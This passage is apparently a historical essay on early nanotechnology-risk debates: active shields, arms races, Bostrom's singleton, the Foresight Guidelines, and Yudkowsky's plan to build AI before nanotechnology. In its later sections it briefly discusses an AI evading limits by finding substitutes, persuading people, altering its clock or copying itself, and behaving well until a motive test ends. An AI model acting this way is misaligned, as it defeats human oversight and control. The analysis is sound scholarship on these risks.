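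Once both sides had armed, shooting first would also be an advantage. Nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate, but Gubrud thought new weapons might disable nuclear arsenals, so governments would be less confident that they could retaliate. They would also have less warning, because their forces would be in close contact at sea and in space, and hidden sabotage devices would make it hard to tell whether a war had already begun. He expected the same instability if advanced AI fully automated military production, so his argument does not depend on assemblers.

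Trade might not restrain the rivals either. Gubrud expected local production from local materials to replace much trade, just as countries began to compete for newly usable resources in the oceans and in space. *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, makes a similar case. It credits mutually assured destruction and the interdependence of nations with preventing a third world war, and argues that nanotechnology threatens both.

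Gubrud proposed an integrated international security system that would combine arms control, inspection and limits on national forces. He admitted that it would require unprecedented cooperation and could collapse if states kept threatening one another. The system also depended on inspection, which Drexler had thought almost impossible for weapons too small to see.

### Bostrom's case for pre-emptive force

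In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom took up both arguments and cited both men. He inferred from the imbalance between attack and defence that there would probably be a "period of vulnerability", when dangerous replicators were possible but no effective shield existed. Even a shield that could stop a small group of terrorists would not remove the danger of an arms race between states.

He then described a case in which a leading laboratory has just built a fairly general assembler. People can already predict that dangerous replicators will be much easier to build than a reliable defence, and designs for such replicators may be on the internet. Because most of the research is public, other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. Sooner or later someone will release a replicator that destroys the biosphere.

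Bostrom concluded that the only option would be to stop assemblers from spreading until a defence was ready. States would agree to limit the use of assemblers rather than ban it completely, and would accept thorough monitoring. If a state refused, the others would try persuasion, then pressure, and finally force. He thought the usual objection to violating a country's sovereignty would not apply, because a state that pressed on without controls would endanger everyone more than if it fired several nuclear missiles in random directions. The attackers should use no more force than they needed, and perhaps compensate the country's people afterwards. He wanted public discussion well in advance, because democracies find it difficult to act without public support and there might be no chance to act after the first visible demonstration of the danger.

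It is hard to deny that some force could be justified if one release would kill everyone and a release is nearly certain, but it is difficult to know that those conditions hold. Assemblers are easy to hide, which makes them hard to regulate and means that a coalition might attack a country that had none or miss one that did. Bostrom himself listed as an open question how much harder it would be to design a global defence than a replicator that could survive in the wild. His policy could also increase the danger before any attack, because a government that expects to be attacked if others discover its assemblers has good reason to hide them, or to quickly become strong enough to deter an attack. Gubrud described a similar instability.

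Drexler had argued that conquest could not stop the research. Bostrom's proposal is more limited than conquest, because it seeks temporary controls and would leave the offending country in existence. But both men needed someone strong enough to make every state comply.

### The Sysop and the singleton

Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligent protector that would regulate all matter and prevent harm. He called it the "Sysop", after the system operator who runs a shared computer. Unlike a shield, which destroys dangerous machines after somebody has built them, a Sysop could prevent them from being built. It could also prevent harm that had nothing to do with nanotechnology. Defining a dangerous replicator, as the designers of a shield must, is already difficult, but a Sysop's designers would have to define harm in general or create a mind they could trust to work it out. If they gave it the wrong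 goals, nobody would have the power to oppose it.

Yudkowsky may have drawn on Drexler's idea of active shields when he proposed the Sysop. The Sysop and the shields are both automatic and worldwide, and he belonged to the list on which Butler and others discussed shields. But this does not show that he did, since anyone who expects a very powerful and friendly AI might think of asking it to keep the peace.

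In *What is a Singleton?* (2005, published in a journal in 2006), Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside. Bostrom wrote that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. He wanted a good one because it could solve coordination problems that might defeat a world with many independent powers.

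The race that Gubrud described looks like such a problem, but Bostrom was trying to solve a different one in the appendix where he proposed a singleton. The resemblance therefore doesn't show that the singleton grew out of the active shield, although Bostrom did know about shields. He cited Drexler on them in his 2002 paper, thanked Gubrud for comments, and had presented an earlier version at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001.

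Bostrom assumed that uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly and so evolve far faster than people. The things humans value might not help anyone compete in such a world. Someone who spent resources on "hobbies", Bostrom's word for activities that were not as productive as possible, would lose ground to someone who did not. Without nearly perfect protection of property, the hobbyists could die out. A society might save them by taxing everyone else, but it would then fall behind any society that did not, so the policy could work only if a single agent held the highest level of power everywhere. Bostrom called this danger an evolutionary "whimper". It might unfold over a very long time, and it does not require a replicator that consumes the biosphere.

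His earlier remarks also point away from shields. In *SI: Singleton and programming*, posted to the Extropians list on 22 November 1998, Bostrom (1998) wrote that he was still looking for a really good definition of a singleton. He said that a singleton could contain many independent minds and had more to do with global efficiency than with unity of mind. As an example, he used a paper by Hanson about a wasteful race to colonise space, since a singleton would not allow such a race.

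The citations therefore support some claims that one idea came from another better than others. They connect Drexler's shield and Gubrud's arms race directly to Bostrom's case for pre-emptive force. They also connect the singleton to Yudkowsky, because the 2002 appendix names a friendly superintelligence as one possible singleton, citing his *Friendly AI 0.9* (2001). The connection between the shield and the singleton is looser. Bostrom wrote in the same paper that the spread of nanotechnology, arms races and the evolutionary whimper might all require a coordinated global strategy, but that does not show that one idea came from the other. In each case a single society that refuses to cooperate can ruin the result for everyone, so a person who started from any of these problems could arrive at the idea of one supreme authority.

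Later writers described the singleton as more like a shield. An entry on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, mentions a friendly AI that would prevent anyone from creating an unfriendly one. It also says that a singleton would end arms races but remove any choice between systems of government. Bostrom took that risk seriously in 2002, when he included a misguided world government and a repressive global regime in his list of existential risks.

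### Shields that watch one another

Writers at the Foresight Institute, where many of these ideas had first circulated, came to argue against a single protector. The Foresight Institute chapter describes two traps. In the first, which it calls "small kills all", dangerous technology becomes so cheap that a few people can destroy civilisation. The second is a central power strong enough to prevent this. Such a power would attract people who wanted to misuse it, and enemies could capture it or blackmail the honest people in charge. Hanson warned that a single world power could destroy civilisation along with itself. Trying to create one is dangerous too, because states that fear a takeover may attack first.

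In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann instead proposed many machines that watch one another. They cited Drexler's 1986 book for the active shield, so the link is well documented. They expected detecting hostile nanotechnology to take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state does. To prevent abuse, the monitoring system would hide its data from people unless somebody crossed a limit that everyone had agreed on beforehand. Their example of an early experiment was ThinThread, a US National Security Agency surveillance programme that encrypted data about individuals until a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked those protections.

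The watchers would also watch each other, and if one malfunctioned or turned hostile, the rest would act against it early. The Foresight Institute chapter calls these "multipolar active shields". They are meant to be mutually suspicious so that no single part has to be incorruptible. Peterson and colleagues wanted anyone to be able to examine the design, and wanted all parties to switch the system on at the same moment so that nobody gained an advantage by going first.

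This is a better answer to nanarchy than a single automatic police force would be, but it needs watchers that fail independently. If they all run the same faulty software, one attack could capture most of them and give the attacker a worldwide police force. For this reason, Peterson and colleagues treated secure computers as a precondition. They wrote that engineers had known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but that industry had built a multi-trillion-dollar system on insecure foundations, which would be very hard to replace. They did not expect a disaster to change this, because after a major breach people would probably spend even more on the methods that had just failed.

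It is also unclear how much this differs from a singleton. The three expected their system to have "an effective monopoly of force", and Bostrom had allowed that a singleton could contain many independent groups. Much depends on whether anyone could change the rules. If some group could rewrite them for everyone, it would be the single highest agency that Bostrom defined. Otherwise the world would have a fixed constitution and no ruler, which is safer from a coup but leaves any mistake in the rules in force. All the major powers would also have to agree to install the system. If a state refused, the others would face the choice Bostrom described in 2002, between leaving it alone with its assemblers and using force.

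## The nanotechnologists' safety rules and how far they apply to AI

The world needs an active shield only if somebody builds a replicator that can live in the wild. Some of the people who had written about shields also tried to prevent this by drawing up rules for engineers and designing machines that could not replicate out of control, even if their makers were careless. This approach did not require a world power, and work on it could start before anyone had an assembler.

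### The Foresight Guidelines

In February 1999 the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a workshop in Monterey, California, to draft guidelines for developing molecular nanotechnology. The participants included Drexler, Peterson, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle and the law professor Glenn Reynolds. They modeled the guidelines on the rules that the US National Institutes of Health had issued in the 1970s for recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Privately funded laboratories had kept voluntarily submitting experiments for review under those rules. The comparison is imperfect, because the biologists were regulating experiments they could already do, while nobody could build an assembler.

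The participants were still debating whether the draft was ready to publish when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to a much larger audience in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Hughes (2007) recounts in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that Joy wanted people to "relinquish" the emerging biological, information and nanotechnologies. The institute invited Joy to discuss the draft in May, and he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. The institute announced the first public version on 14 June, in *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000).

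The drafters rejected relinquishment, arguing that a 99.99 percent effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignored the ban. They also did not endorse any treaty as a group.

The nanotechnologists' central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They suggested several ways to ensure this. A replicator could depend on an artificial fuel, or on artificial "vitamins" not found in nature. Designers could also route its control signals so that no part worked alone, and program it to stop working on a set date.

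Another rule dealt with copying errors. Living things evolve because many copying errors leave a working organism, and a few improve it. The rule called for any replicator that carried its own blueprint to store it in encrypted form, so that a single error would turn the whole blueprint into nonsense and natural selection would have nothing to work on. Encryption protects against accidental change, but not against a person who has the key and wants a more dangerous machine.

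The remaining rules applied to people. Developers would keep audit trails and protect their designs from theft, and those who complied would get cheaper insurance. Anyone could use most of the products, but only those who had agreed to the rules would get the technology for making them. In version 4, published in 2004, the Foresight Institute turned the rules into scorecards on which companies, professionals and regulators would grade themselves from 0 to 5. The drafters hoped that later versions would become specific enough to enforce by law, possibly with random inspections.

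The rules had limited outside support. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book by Merkle and the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, the first corporate supporter was Zyvex, a nanotechnology company. But Merkle and Freitas both worked there and had helped draft the rules, so its endorsement was hardly independent. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the rules might be "a bit too cautious".

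The Guidelines also influenced the wording of a bill that the US House of Representatives passed in May 2003. The bill called for a study of safe nanotechnology that would cover self-replicating machines, encryption, defensive technologies and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

### Instructions from outside

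Drexler's 1986 assembler carried its instructions on a tape. Merkle developed an alternative, the "broadcast architecture", in which a central computer sends instructions to many very simple constructors. Each constructor carries out commands such as moving its arm one nanometre to the left. It stores no instructions of its own, so it cannot copy itself once the signal stops. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* records that Merkle called these constructors "gutless wonders".

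Freitas and Merkle listed three advantages of this design. The part that has to replicate becomes smaller and simpler, operators can quickly switch it to a new product, and it is "inherently safe" because it cannot function alone. They compared the design to a living cell, in which the nucleus sends chemical instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes.

The cell also illustrates a weakness of this design, since viruses multiply by getting ribosomes to follow viral instructions. A constructor that obeys every signal is only as safe as the transmitter and the people who control it, which is one reason to encrypt the instructions.

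### How much warning people would have

Rules do not stop people who ignore them, so it matters how quickly others would notice an outbreak. Freitas (2000) tried to calculate this in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. He estimated that the simplest replicator able to consume all kinds of living matter would have about 70 million atoms and take at least 100 seconds to copy itself. The descendants of one such machine would use up the biosphere's carbon in about two hours if nothing else slowed them down.

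Replicators drifting on the wind from a single site would need about a month to spread around the world. But an attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to 40 minutes.

Heat is a stricter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules, roughly as much as burning three litres of petrol. Replicators that worked too fast would boil or burn their food. If they warmed the Earth by no more than about 4°C, which he thought was near the threshold for immediate detection, they would need about 20 months to finish. Faster ones would be detectable sooner. He therefore recommended that satellites continuously monitor the Earth's surface in infrared for unexplained hot spots.

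In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), the Extropian Hal Finney welcomed Freitas's numbers but doubted his conclusion. He pointed out that an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would design replicators to waste little heat, and that even plants use less than 100 megajoules per kilogram. Freitas had also described a faster attack, in which the replicators let the Earth's average temperature rise to 27°C and finish in about seven months. Finney calculated that at 10 megajoules per kilogram this attack would take about three weeks. At 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which Drexler thought possible in theory, the same calculation gives about six hours. Freitas had already said that no known design was anywhere near that efficient, but this is reassuring only about early replicators.

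Finney also objected that detecting an outbreak does not stop it. To protect all plants, animals and fungi, Freitas imagined about 10²¹ microscopic robots that would enter and inspect every cell about once a year. Finney replied that this would be among the most sophisticated nanotechnology imaginable, while the attackers in the same paper were less efficient than a green plant. In other words, Freitas had given the defenders a large technical lead without explaining how they would get it.

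Some replicators would give little warning through heat. Freitas considered airborne machines that would run on sunlight and build copies of themselves from carbon in the air. He estimated that they would go from blocking one percent of the sunlight to covering the whole sky in about three and a half hours. Growth would then slow because the machines would shade one another, and he expected defenders to catch up by sweeping the air with extremely fine nets. One full sweep would take about a day.

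### From accidents to misuse

Freitas thought that a replicator able to consume the biosphere was very unlikely to arise by accident, because designing one would take a long and deliberate effort. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that manufacturers had no reason to design one, because factories would make products better. In these factories, fixed molecular tools would make tiny parts, and larger tools would join them in stages until the product reached ordinary size. A machine removed from such a factory would be inert.

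Version 4 of the Guidelines adopted this argument and recommended manufacturing systems with no self-replicating machines. It counted a machine as self-replicating only if it contained both the equipment and the instructions to build another like itself. A desktop factory might have the equipment, and would then meet the definition if its owner loaded the plans for a second factory. Such a factory could not supply itself in the wild, so it would not become grey goo, but the danger of a sudden arms build-up remained.

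In *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators*, the Foresight Institute wanted attention to shift from accidents, which now seemed less likely, to who would use the technology and how. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix had co-founded, also concentrated on misuse and arms races. An earlier study had placed possible regulations on a single scale, from giving up the technology to leaving it unrestricted. The center's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* proposed controlling the factories and their products separately. A government might, for example, let anyone make shoes or medicines in a factory that users could not reprogram to make weapons. The center warned that too much restriction would encourage secret development.

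This is a sensible way to regulate companies and private owners, but it does less to limit an arms race, because the governments that would enforce the restrictions are also the most likely to want the weapons.

### Which rules have a counterpart for AI

The rules for developers carry over to AI fairly easily. An AI laboratory can keep audit trails, accept inspections, protect its designs from theft and buy insurance. The argument against a ban also carries over, as Drexler recognised in 1986. The scorecards would have the same weakness, since a laboratory in a race has a strong reason to grade itself generously.

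The rules for the machines are much harder to apply to AI. A replicator stops without its artificial vitamin, but an AI that can plan might look for a substitute for whatever it lacks or try to persuade somebody to supply it. Dependence on electricity or special chips would limit an AI only until it found a way around the problem, and its builders are usually trying to make it better at solving problems of that kind. A termination date has the same weakness if the AI can change the clock or copy itself first. For similar reasons, people on the Extropians and SL4 lists argued about whether anyone could keep a superintelligence confined.

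The encrypted blueprint also has a counterpart in AI, the digital signature, which lets a computer detect altered programs and refuse to run them. But a seed AI improves by altering itself, so a strict version of this rule would forbid seed AI. A looser version might let the AI change its methods but not its goals, if its designers could separate the two.

Broadcast control might even make a superintelligence more dangerous. The constructors are safe because they have no intelligence, and Freitas and Merkle wrote that the safety is clearest when the central computer is large and under direct human control. If a superintelligence ran on that computer or took it over, it would control a huge number of machines that obeyed every instruction.

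Detection is also difficult. Large computers give off heat, so a satellite might find the building, but the heat would not show what program was running inside.

Freitas called for an immediate moratorium on artificial life in non-biological hardware, meaning machines that forage and copy themselves, but he exempted software simulations as essential preparatory work. The exemption was reasonable for a paper about grey goo, since a simulated replicator cannot consume plants or animals. Freitas thanked Yudkowsky, among others, for comments on the paper. Later that year, Yudkowsky co-founded an institute to build a self-improving program.

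### Building in a conscience

J. Storrs Hall was one of the few people who worked on both problems. He was a research fellow at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing with a background in AI and robotics, and Freitas credited him with the word "aerovore" for the airborne replicator. In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall (2000) argued that builders should not simply program machines to treat humans as a special case, because machines smarter than people would find the loopholes or reprogram themselves. He still wanted engineers to build in safety from the start, as a conscience that the machine would have its own reasons to keep.

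Hall compared moral codes to grammar because he thought people are born ready to learn one, and that the codes vary but have much in common. A code often makes people act against their own interests and common sense. It survives because groups that follow it tend to prosper, sometimes for reasons no member understands. In this sense, Hall wrote, "the codes are smarter than the people are". He thought intelligent machines would need moral codes too, because they would face the same problems of cooperation.

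He expected that machines left to themselves would eventually develop consciences, but only after many societies of AIs had exhausted themselves fighting one another and died out. He did not want to wait for that. He thought that if people understood their own moral sense well enough to build something like it into machines, the machines would see its value and not try to get around it.

This last step is the most doubtful. A conscience is useful to a machine that has to cooperate with others of about equal power, but after a hard takeoff one AI might have no equals. Hall's theory suggests that morality would then be at risk, since he wrote that selection stops working on the code of a dominant culture. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, he later discussed the case of a psychopathic AI that suddenly achieves universal dominance. As an alternative, he proposed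 that AIs would evolve "unselfish genes" and become more moral than people. But that evolution needs time and more than one AI, and a hard takeoff might not allow either.

Peter Voss, a senior associate of the Foresight Institute, criticised Hall's essay on the institute's website. He thought Hall had not justified making the group's success the aim of morality, and had been wrong to reject a morality derived by reason. If reasoning alone can lead a machine to the right morality, making it more intelligent should also make it safer. But if Hall was right, its builders have to supply at least the beginnings of a conscience, and Hall admitted that there had been virtually no research on how to do that.

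Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin came closer to proposing Guidelines for AI. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he argued that people have to accept the competitive motives they evolved with but can design the motives of machines. He wanted a broad political movement to regulate those motives, because he feared that intelligent machines would end the roughly equal distribution of intelligence on which social equality depends. Rules about motives would be harder to enforce than rules about replicators. An inspector could test a replicator by taking away its artificial vitamin and checking that it stopped, but a machine that understood a test of its motives could behave well until the test was over.

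## The argument for building AI before nanotechnology

Yudkowsky did not expect shields or safety rules to save people from nanotechnology. In a message to the Extropians list on 5 January 1999, he called active shields "a pipe dream". He accepted that they might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but thought military replicators would always defeat them. In his view, humanity's main hope was "a quick kill via AI", which meant building a superintelligence before anybody could build the weapons.

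A year later, Yudkowsky had expanded this into a book-length plan. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described the programs to write, the people to recruit and the money to raise, and proposed a Singularity Institute to organise the work. He co-founded the institute that July.

### Why AI had to come first

Yudkowsky's goal in the plan was a "Singularity", by which he meant that at least one transhuman mind (one more intelligent than any human) would exist and have enough power to prevent catastrophe. He defined failure as any event that killed all intelligent life in the Solar System, since nobody would then be left to try again.

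He believed that nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and that people could not prevent its military use for long. He also thought that only a transhuman mind would be powerful enough to end the danger, and that AI was the fastest way to create one. He concluded that a seed AI had to succeed before nanotechnology could kill everyone.

Yudkowsky feared war more than accidents. In January 1999 he had listed grey goo among the most likely ways for humanity to die, but in the plan he called nanowar far more likely and far more deadly. He took much of his reasoning from Gubrud's paper on arms races, which he considered the only halfway sane analysis he had seen. He thought nanotechnological weapons would be more destructive than nuclear ones, easier to develop unnoticed, better for a first strike and more rewarding to use. He therefore expected deterrence to fail,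 and thought nuclear powers that felt threatened might attack before the new weapons were ready.

Gubrud had given good reasons to expect an unstable arms race. An argument for extinction must also show that the resulting war would leave no survivors, and Yudkowsky said much less about that. He admitted in an appendix that he could not find an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, or of how long the software for each stage would take. He also found it hard to imagine how governments would react. He still saw a significant probability that everyone would die. This uncertainty about how a crisis would unfold was a reason to worry, but also a reason not to be confident about the outcome.

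In considering whether people could hold nanotechnology back, Yudkowsky planned on the assumption that in any large group at least one person will do the thing you are worried about. The Foresight Institute had used a similar argument against bans, but Yudkowsky applied it to almost every arrangement short of a superintelligence. His argument holds if the yearly risk stays constant. A two percent chance of catastrophe each year, for example, leaves only about a 36 percent chance of getting through fifty years. But defences and treaties might improve, and if the yearly risk falls quickly enough, the cumulative risk never comes close to certainty.

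Yudkowsky thought human life as we know it was unstable and would end when people either destroyed themselves or invented better minds. A powerful enough mind might end the danger permanently, but only if it wanted to. He left its goals to the engineers who understood the program best, because he thought such people were unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal". He dreaded a board of directors losing its nerve when the seed AI was almost ready and demanding "unworkable Asimov Laws", a reference to the rules that robots obey in Isaac Asimov's stories. He thought leaving the seed AI alone was one of the risks people had to take. In the plan, he explained in detail why AI had to be built quickly, but said much less about why it would be safe.

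Yudkowsky doubted that a private team could build AI fast enough, so he proposed releasing a free AI program that would help ordinary programmers write and debug software. Companies would adopt it to save money, thousands of volunteers would improve it, and the final seed AI project would use their improvements. He considered EURISKO the best existing example of a seed AI and thought that matching it would be enough for the first stages. After the institute was founded, he added a note that much of this plan was obsolete. A better understanding of seed AI had persuaded him that a private team might manage with fewer resources, and the institute did not plan to publish its code as it worked.

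He treated regulation mainly as a source of delay. He suggested keeping copies of the project's materials in several countries and being prepared to move to Australia or even China. If a government banned AI altogether, he thought the programmers might have to work anonymously. Avoiding public control of a technology he expected to decide humanity's future makes sense if a delay of a few years would probably kill everyone, but it is hard to justify otherwise.

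### The forecasts

Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others came first. His best guesses were nanotechnology in 2010 or earlier, AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040. AI was about ten years behind nanotechnology, but he thought it could catch up because it was relatively easy to invest in and accelerate. He thought uploading, which some list members preferred, was too far behind to arrive first.

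Yudkowsky wanted to finish the AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. In *SITE*, his New Year's Day announcement of the plan, he gave 2010 as the target "assuming we get started soon" (Yudkowsky, 2000). In the plan itself, he explained that these dates were the probable deadline for finishing before more destructive technologies arrived, not the dates he considered most likely.

Yudkowsky's date for nanotechnology was a guess based on other people's guesses. Drexler had predicted 2015 in a 1995 magazine article. Yudkowsky combined this with other experts' opinions and later developments to get a midpoint of 2012, then moved the date earlier after reports of technical breakthroughs and large investments. A breakthrough in moving single atoms brings an assembler closer, but it is little help in estimating how many more breakthroughs are needed.

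Yudkowsky's best-known figures come from a March 1999 message, which den Otter, another list member, quoted in a reply on 25 March. Yudkowsky wrote that nanowar could come as early as 2003 and would most realistically come before 2015. He thought a seed AI might succeed in 2006 at best, but that 2020 was more realistic. He gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less".

*Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a later satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, changes the meaning of that last figure by reporting that Yudkowsky forecast a more than 70 percent chance that nanotechnology would cause human extinction. His 30 percent was the overall chance of survival, and it already allowed for AI arriving in time. The other 70 percent included every way humanity might fail to survive, so it doesn't show what risk he assigned to nanotechnology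 alone.

The Singularity Institute was more hopeful about its own work. In October 2000 its website, which the satirical post quotes, gave a best guess that its AI would become transhuman between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The date Yudkowsky considered most realistic for AI had become about ten years earlier in little more than a year and a half, although he and his colleagues warned that the new date depended heavily on funding. By the end of 2015, there had been no nanowar and nobody had built an assembler.

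### Plans for losing the race

Yudkowsky feared that nanotechnology already had too large a head start, so the plan includes a section on what to do if it came first. The priority would be to keep some people alive, most likely in survival stations in space. The stations would have to support life indefinitely, hold enough people to found a new society and be ready before nanotechnological weapons were. He wanted engineers to apply Drexler's idea of "design ahead" to the stations.

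Billy Brown, a frequent contributor to the list, had already objected in March 1999 to a similar idea, den Otter's suggestion of escaping to Mars. Brown argued that an industrial civilisation needs hundreds of thousands of specialists, and probably several million people to keep its technology advancing. Yudkowsky wanted survivors because he thought they would eventually build an AI. Unless assemblers could do most of the specialists' work, people on a small station might survive but be unable to build one.

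Yudkowsky thought the most effective preparation was to design a "brute-force" seed AI that could run only on nanocomputers, the extremely fast computers that molecular nanotechnology should make possible. It would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities. His example was IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which by his figures examined two billion moves a second when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, who examined two. But chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so Deep Blue's victory does not show that search can improve a mind. Yudkowsky called whether it can an open question and thought human evolution gave some reason to try.

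Yudkowsky therefore saw nanotechnology both as a danger that AI should arrive before and as a source of the computers he might need to build it. On 15 March 2000, he wished another list member luck in preventing nanowar but called the task hopeless in the long run (Yudkowsky, 2000). He recommended delaying the war for at least a couple of years after the invention of nanocomputers, developing them as quickly as possible, and getting them to four researchers: Douglas Hofstadter, Lenat, Hans Moravec and himself. If governments regulated nanocomputers, he wrote, four or five licences would be enough.

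He asked for at least 10¹⁷ operations per second and 10¹⁴ bytes of memory, but said he probably could not succeed by brute force with so little. With 10²¹ operations per second and 10¹⁶ bytes, he expected to get a hundred times human capacity at a hundred times human speed, which implies that he put the human brain at about 10¹⁷ operations per second. With another thousandfold increase in both, he could let a population of AIs evolve.

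This advice conflicts with his wish to build AI before nanotechnology arrives. Faster progress on nanocomputers would probably bring the weapons closer too, so it helps only if the computers arrive well before the weapons or someone can prevent war in the meantime. An AI built this way might also be harder to trust. Engineers have some chance of understanding a mind they designed piece by piece, but they would know much less about the goals of one that evolved on a very fast computer.

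Another fallback was to attach tiny devices to a person's neurons to make them smart enough to finish the AI. Yudkowsky admitted that this would probably come too late, because machines able to work inside a body would be far more advanced than weapons that worked in the open air. He also considered a nuclear war set off by the prospect of nanotechnology. He expected humanity to survive it, perhaps in Australia, and to face the same race again ten or fifty years later. He suggested storing AI research where it was likely to survive the war, to improve the odds the second time.

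### How suddenly nanotechnology would arrive

The argument for a race assumes that nanotechnology can become deadly before AI arrives. Other list members doubted this, and much of their disagreement was about automated engineering.

On 8 January 1999, Brown described four scenarios for the next century. In one, people build an AI that becomes a "Power", the list's word for a mind vastly beyond human ability, and it decides the fate of humanity. The other three begin with nanotechnology. If automated engineering is much easier than building an assembler, advanced designs are possible as soon as the first assembler works, which overturns society and probably leads to nanowar. If the two problems are about equally hard, almost every technology starts to improve as quickly as computers do, and the first Powers appear within a decade. If automated engineering is harder, or fast computers come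 late, nanotechnology takes decades to mature. Brown bet on the scenario in which the two problems are about equally hard, with a side bet on AI. He thought AI would be the only escape if grey goo proved very easy to make.

Yudkowsky (1999) replied that he would reverse two of the outcomes. He argued that if powerful nanotechnology arrived all at once, its owner could take over the world "without much fuss", or even evacuate the planet. He considered primitive nanotechnology more dangerous because rivals would fight with half-finished weapons, and he expected nanotechnology to start out primitive.

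Brown (1999) largely agreed. He described a "danger zone" in which technology changes too quickly for institutions to adapt, but too slowly for the inventor to solve every problem alone. If it changed faster than that, nobody could threaten the leader. But he doubted that mature nanotechnology could arrive instantly, because people would need primitive nanotechnology, or decades of ordinary progress, to build the computers that could design it.

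Brown's danger zone makes it harder to say whether speeding up or slowing down is safer, because the answer depends on the starting speed. Very fast progress prevents a war between equals by leaving everyone else at the winner's mercy, so its safety also depends on which government or AI wins.

In July 2000, two weeks before the Singularity Institute's founding, list members discussed whether there was a race at all. Fabulich (2000), in *No nanotech before AI*, pointed out that people already had machines that could lift steel and pour concrete, but no robots that could build a skyscraper from a pile of materials and a blueprint. Fabulich argued that an assembler would have the same limitation, and that until somebody automated the planning, nanotechnology would advance as gradually as robotics. Fabulich concluded that useful nanotechnology could not arrive before AI, because developing it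 would require AI.

This is a good reason to doubt that a vat will produce rocket engines unattended a day after the first assembler works. The argument is weaker for weapons, because a government can employ thousands of engineers and doesn't need to automate everything to make something dangerous.

Yudkowsky made roughly this reply on 12 July. He accepted that human engineers might have to supervise every complicated product. He thought the new materials might cost thousands or millions of dollars a gram at first, with the price falling tenfold every year or so and reaching a dollar a kilogram in six to nine years. But cheap diamond alone would give a country better fighter jets, and he expected mass-produced nuclear weapons not long afterwards. He worried that governments would classify nanocomputers as military equipment and keep them from AI researchers. He thought the situation would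 be much worse if nanotechnology came within five years and nobody had a brute-force AI ready.

Robert Bradbury, another list member, was not persuaded. He argued that the United States already had better fighters than anyone else and seldom used them, and that diamond missiles could shoot down diamond fighters. Mass-producing nuclear weapons would still require uranium or plutonium, he said, which inspectors and satellites might detect. Developing biological weapons hadn't led anyone to use nuclear ones, so he asked why nanoweapons should be different. He also thought that the United States was two to ten years ahead and that a shortage of designs would slow everybody down. Eight years after Drexler's *Nanosystems*, nobody had produced an atom-by-atom design for a nanocomputer.

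Bradbury's reply makes extinction look much less certain, but it depends on a comfortable American lead, and Gubrud had expected any such lead to be short. Bradbury's point about uranium is stronger because it concerns a step that cheap manufacturing does not remove.

Hanson estimated how much an assembler would matter to the economy. Manufacturing made up about 17 percent of the US economy, and physical capital such as machinery received about 20 percent of income. Multiplying the two gives roughly 3.5 percent, so making all manufacturing equipment free would be worth about one year of economic growth. AI or uploading would matter far more because either could make labour cheap in every industry.

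John Clark objected that nanotechnology would also replace farming, construction, most transport and much of the service industry, since people could make a new object instead of repairing a broken one. Hanson answered that Clark was describing a machine that could do practically anything. Hanson meant factories with atomic precision, which people would still have to work out how to use. Hibbert, another contributor, used Hanson's example of a bridge to argue that a swarm of assemblers without intelligence could not determine where to put the bridge or how deep to sink its supports.

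Hanson's estimate is a useful correction to the idea that assemblers alone would make everyone rich, but it is less relevant to safety, because armed forces are a small part of most economies and can still destroy them. But he and Fabulich showed that many of the powers people attributed to nanotechnology came from the intelligence directing it. If so, the period in which nanotechnology could kill everyone without AI might be short or never come.

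### Whether hurrying makes AI more dangerous

In March 1999, den Otter raised a different objection, that Yudkowsky overestimated the danger of nanotechnology and underestimated the danger of Powers. He called nanotechnology fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people. He would have accepted almost any consequence to delay the Singularity until he could become a Power himself.

Yudkowsky replied the same day that it made no real difference which human was chosen, because a person whose self survived the change would not kill everyone else. He also rejected the idea that a Power that had once been human would be kinder than an AI. Creating a human Power would require far more sophisticated nanotechnology than one person would need to destroy the world. He did not expect a human Power before 2025, so he thought people were in no position to be choosy.

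The two men returned to the subject in January 2000. Den Otter wrote that without hard evidence people must assume a 50 percent chance that AIs would cause human extinction. "That's good enough for me!" Yudkowsky replied. He may have been teasing, but the answer was consistent with his forecast, since a 50 percent chance of survival is better than one of at most 30 percent.

The coin-toss argument does not address the objection that hurrying itself changes the odds. In September 1999 Eugene Leitl had written that rushing AI was at least as bad as rushing nanotechnology. He thought it foolish to rely on the first superintelligence holding back so that everyone else could catch up. A rushed project has less time to test its ideas about the AI's goals, and a mistake could be as final as a nanowar.

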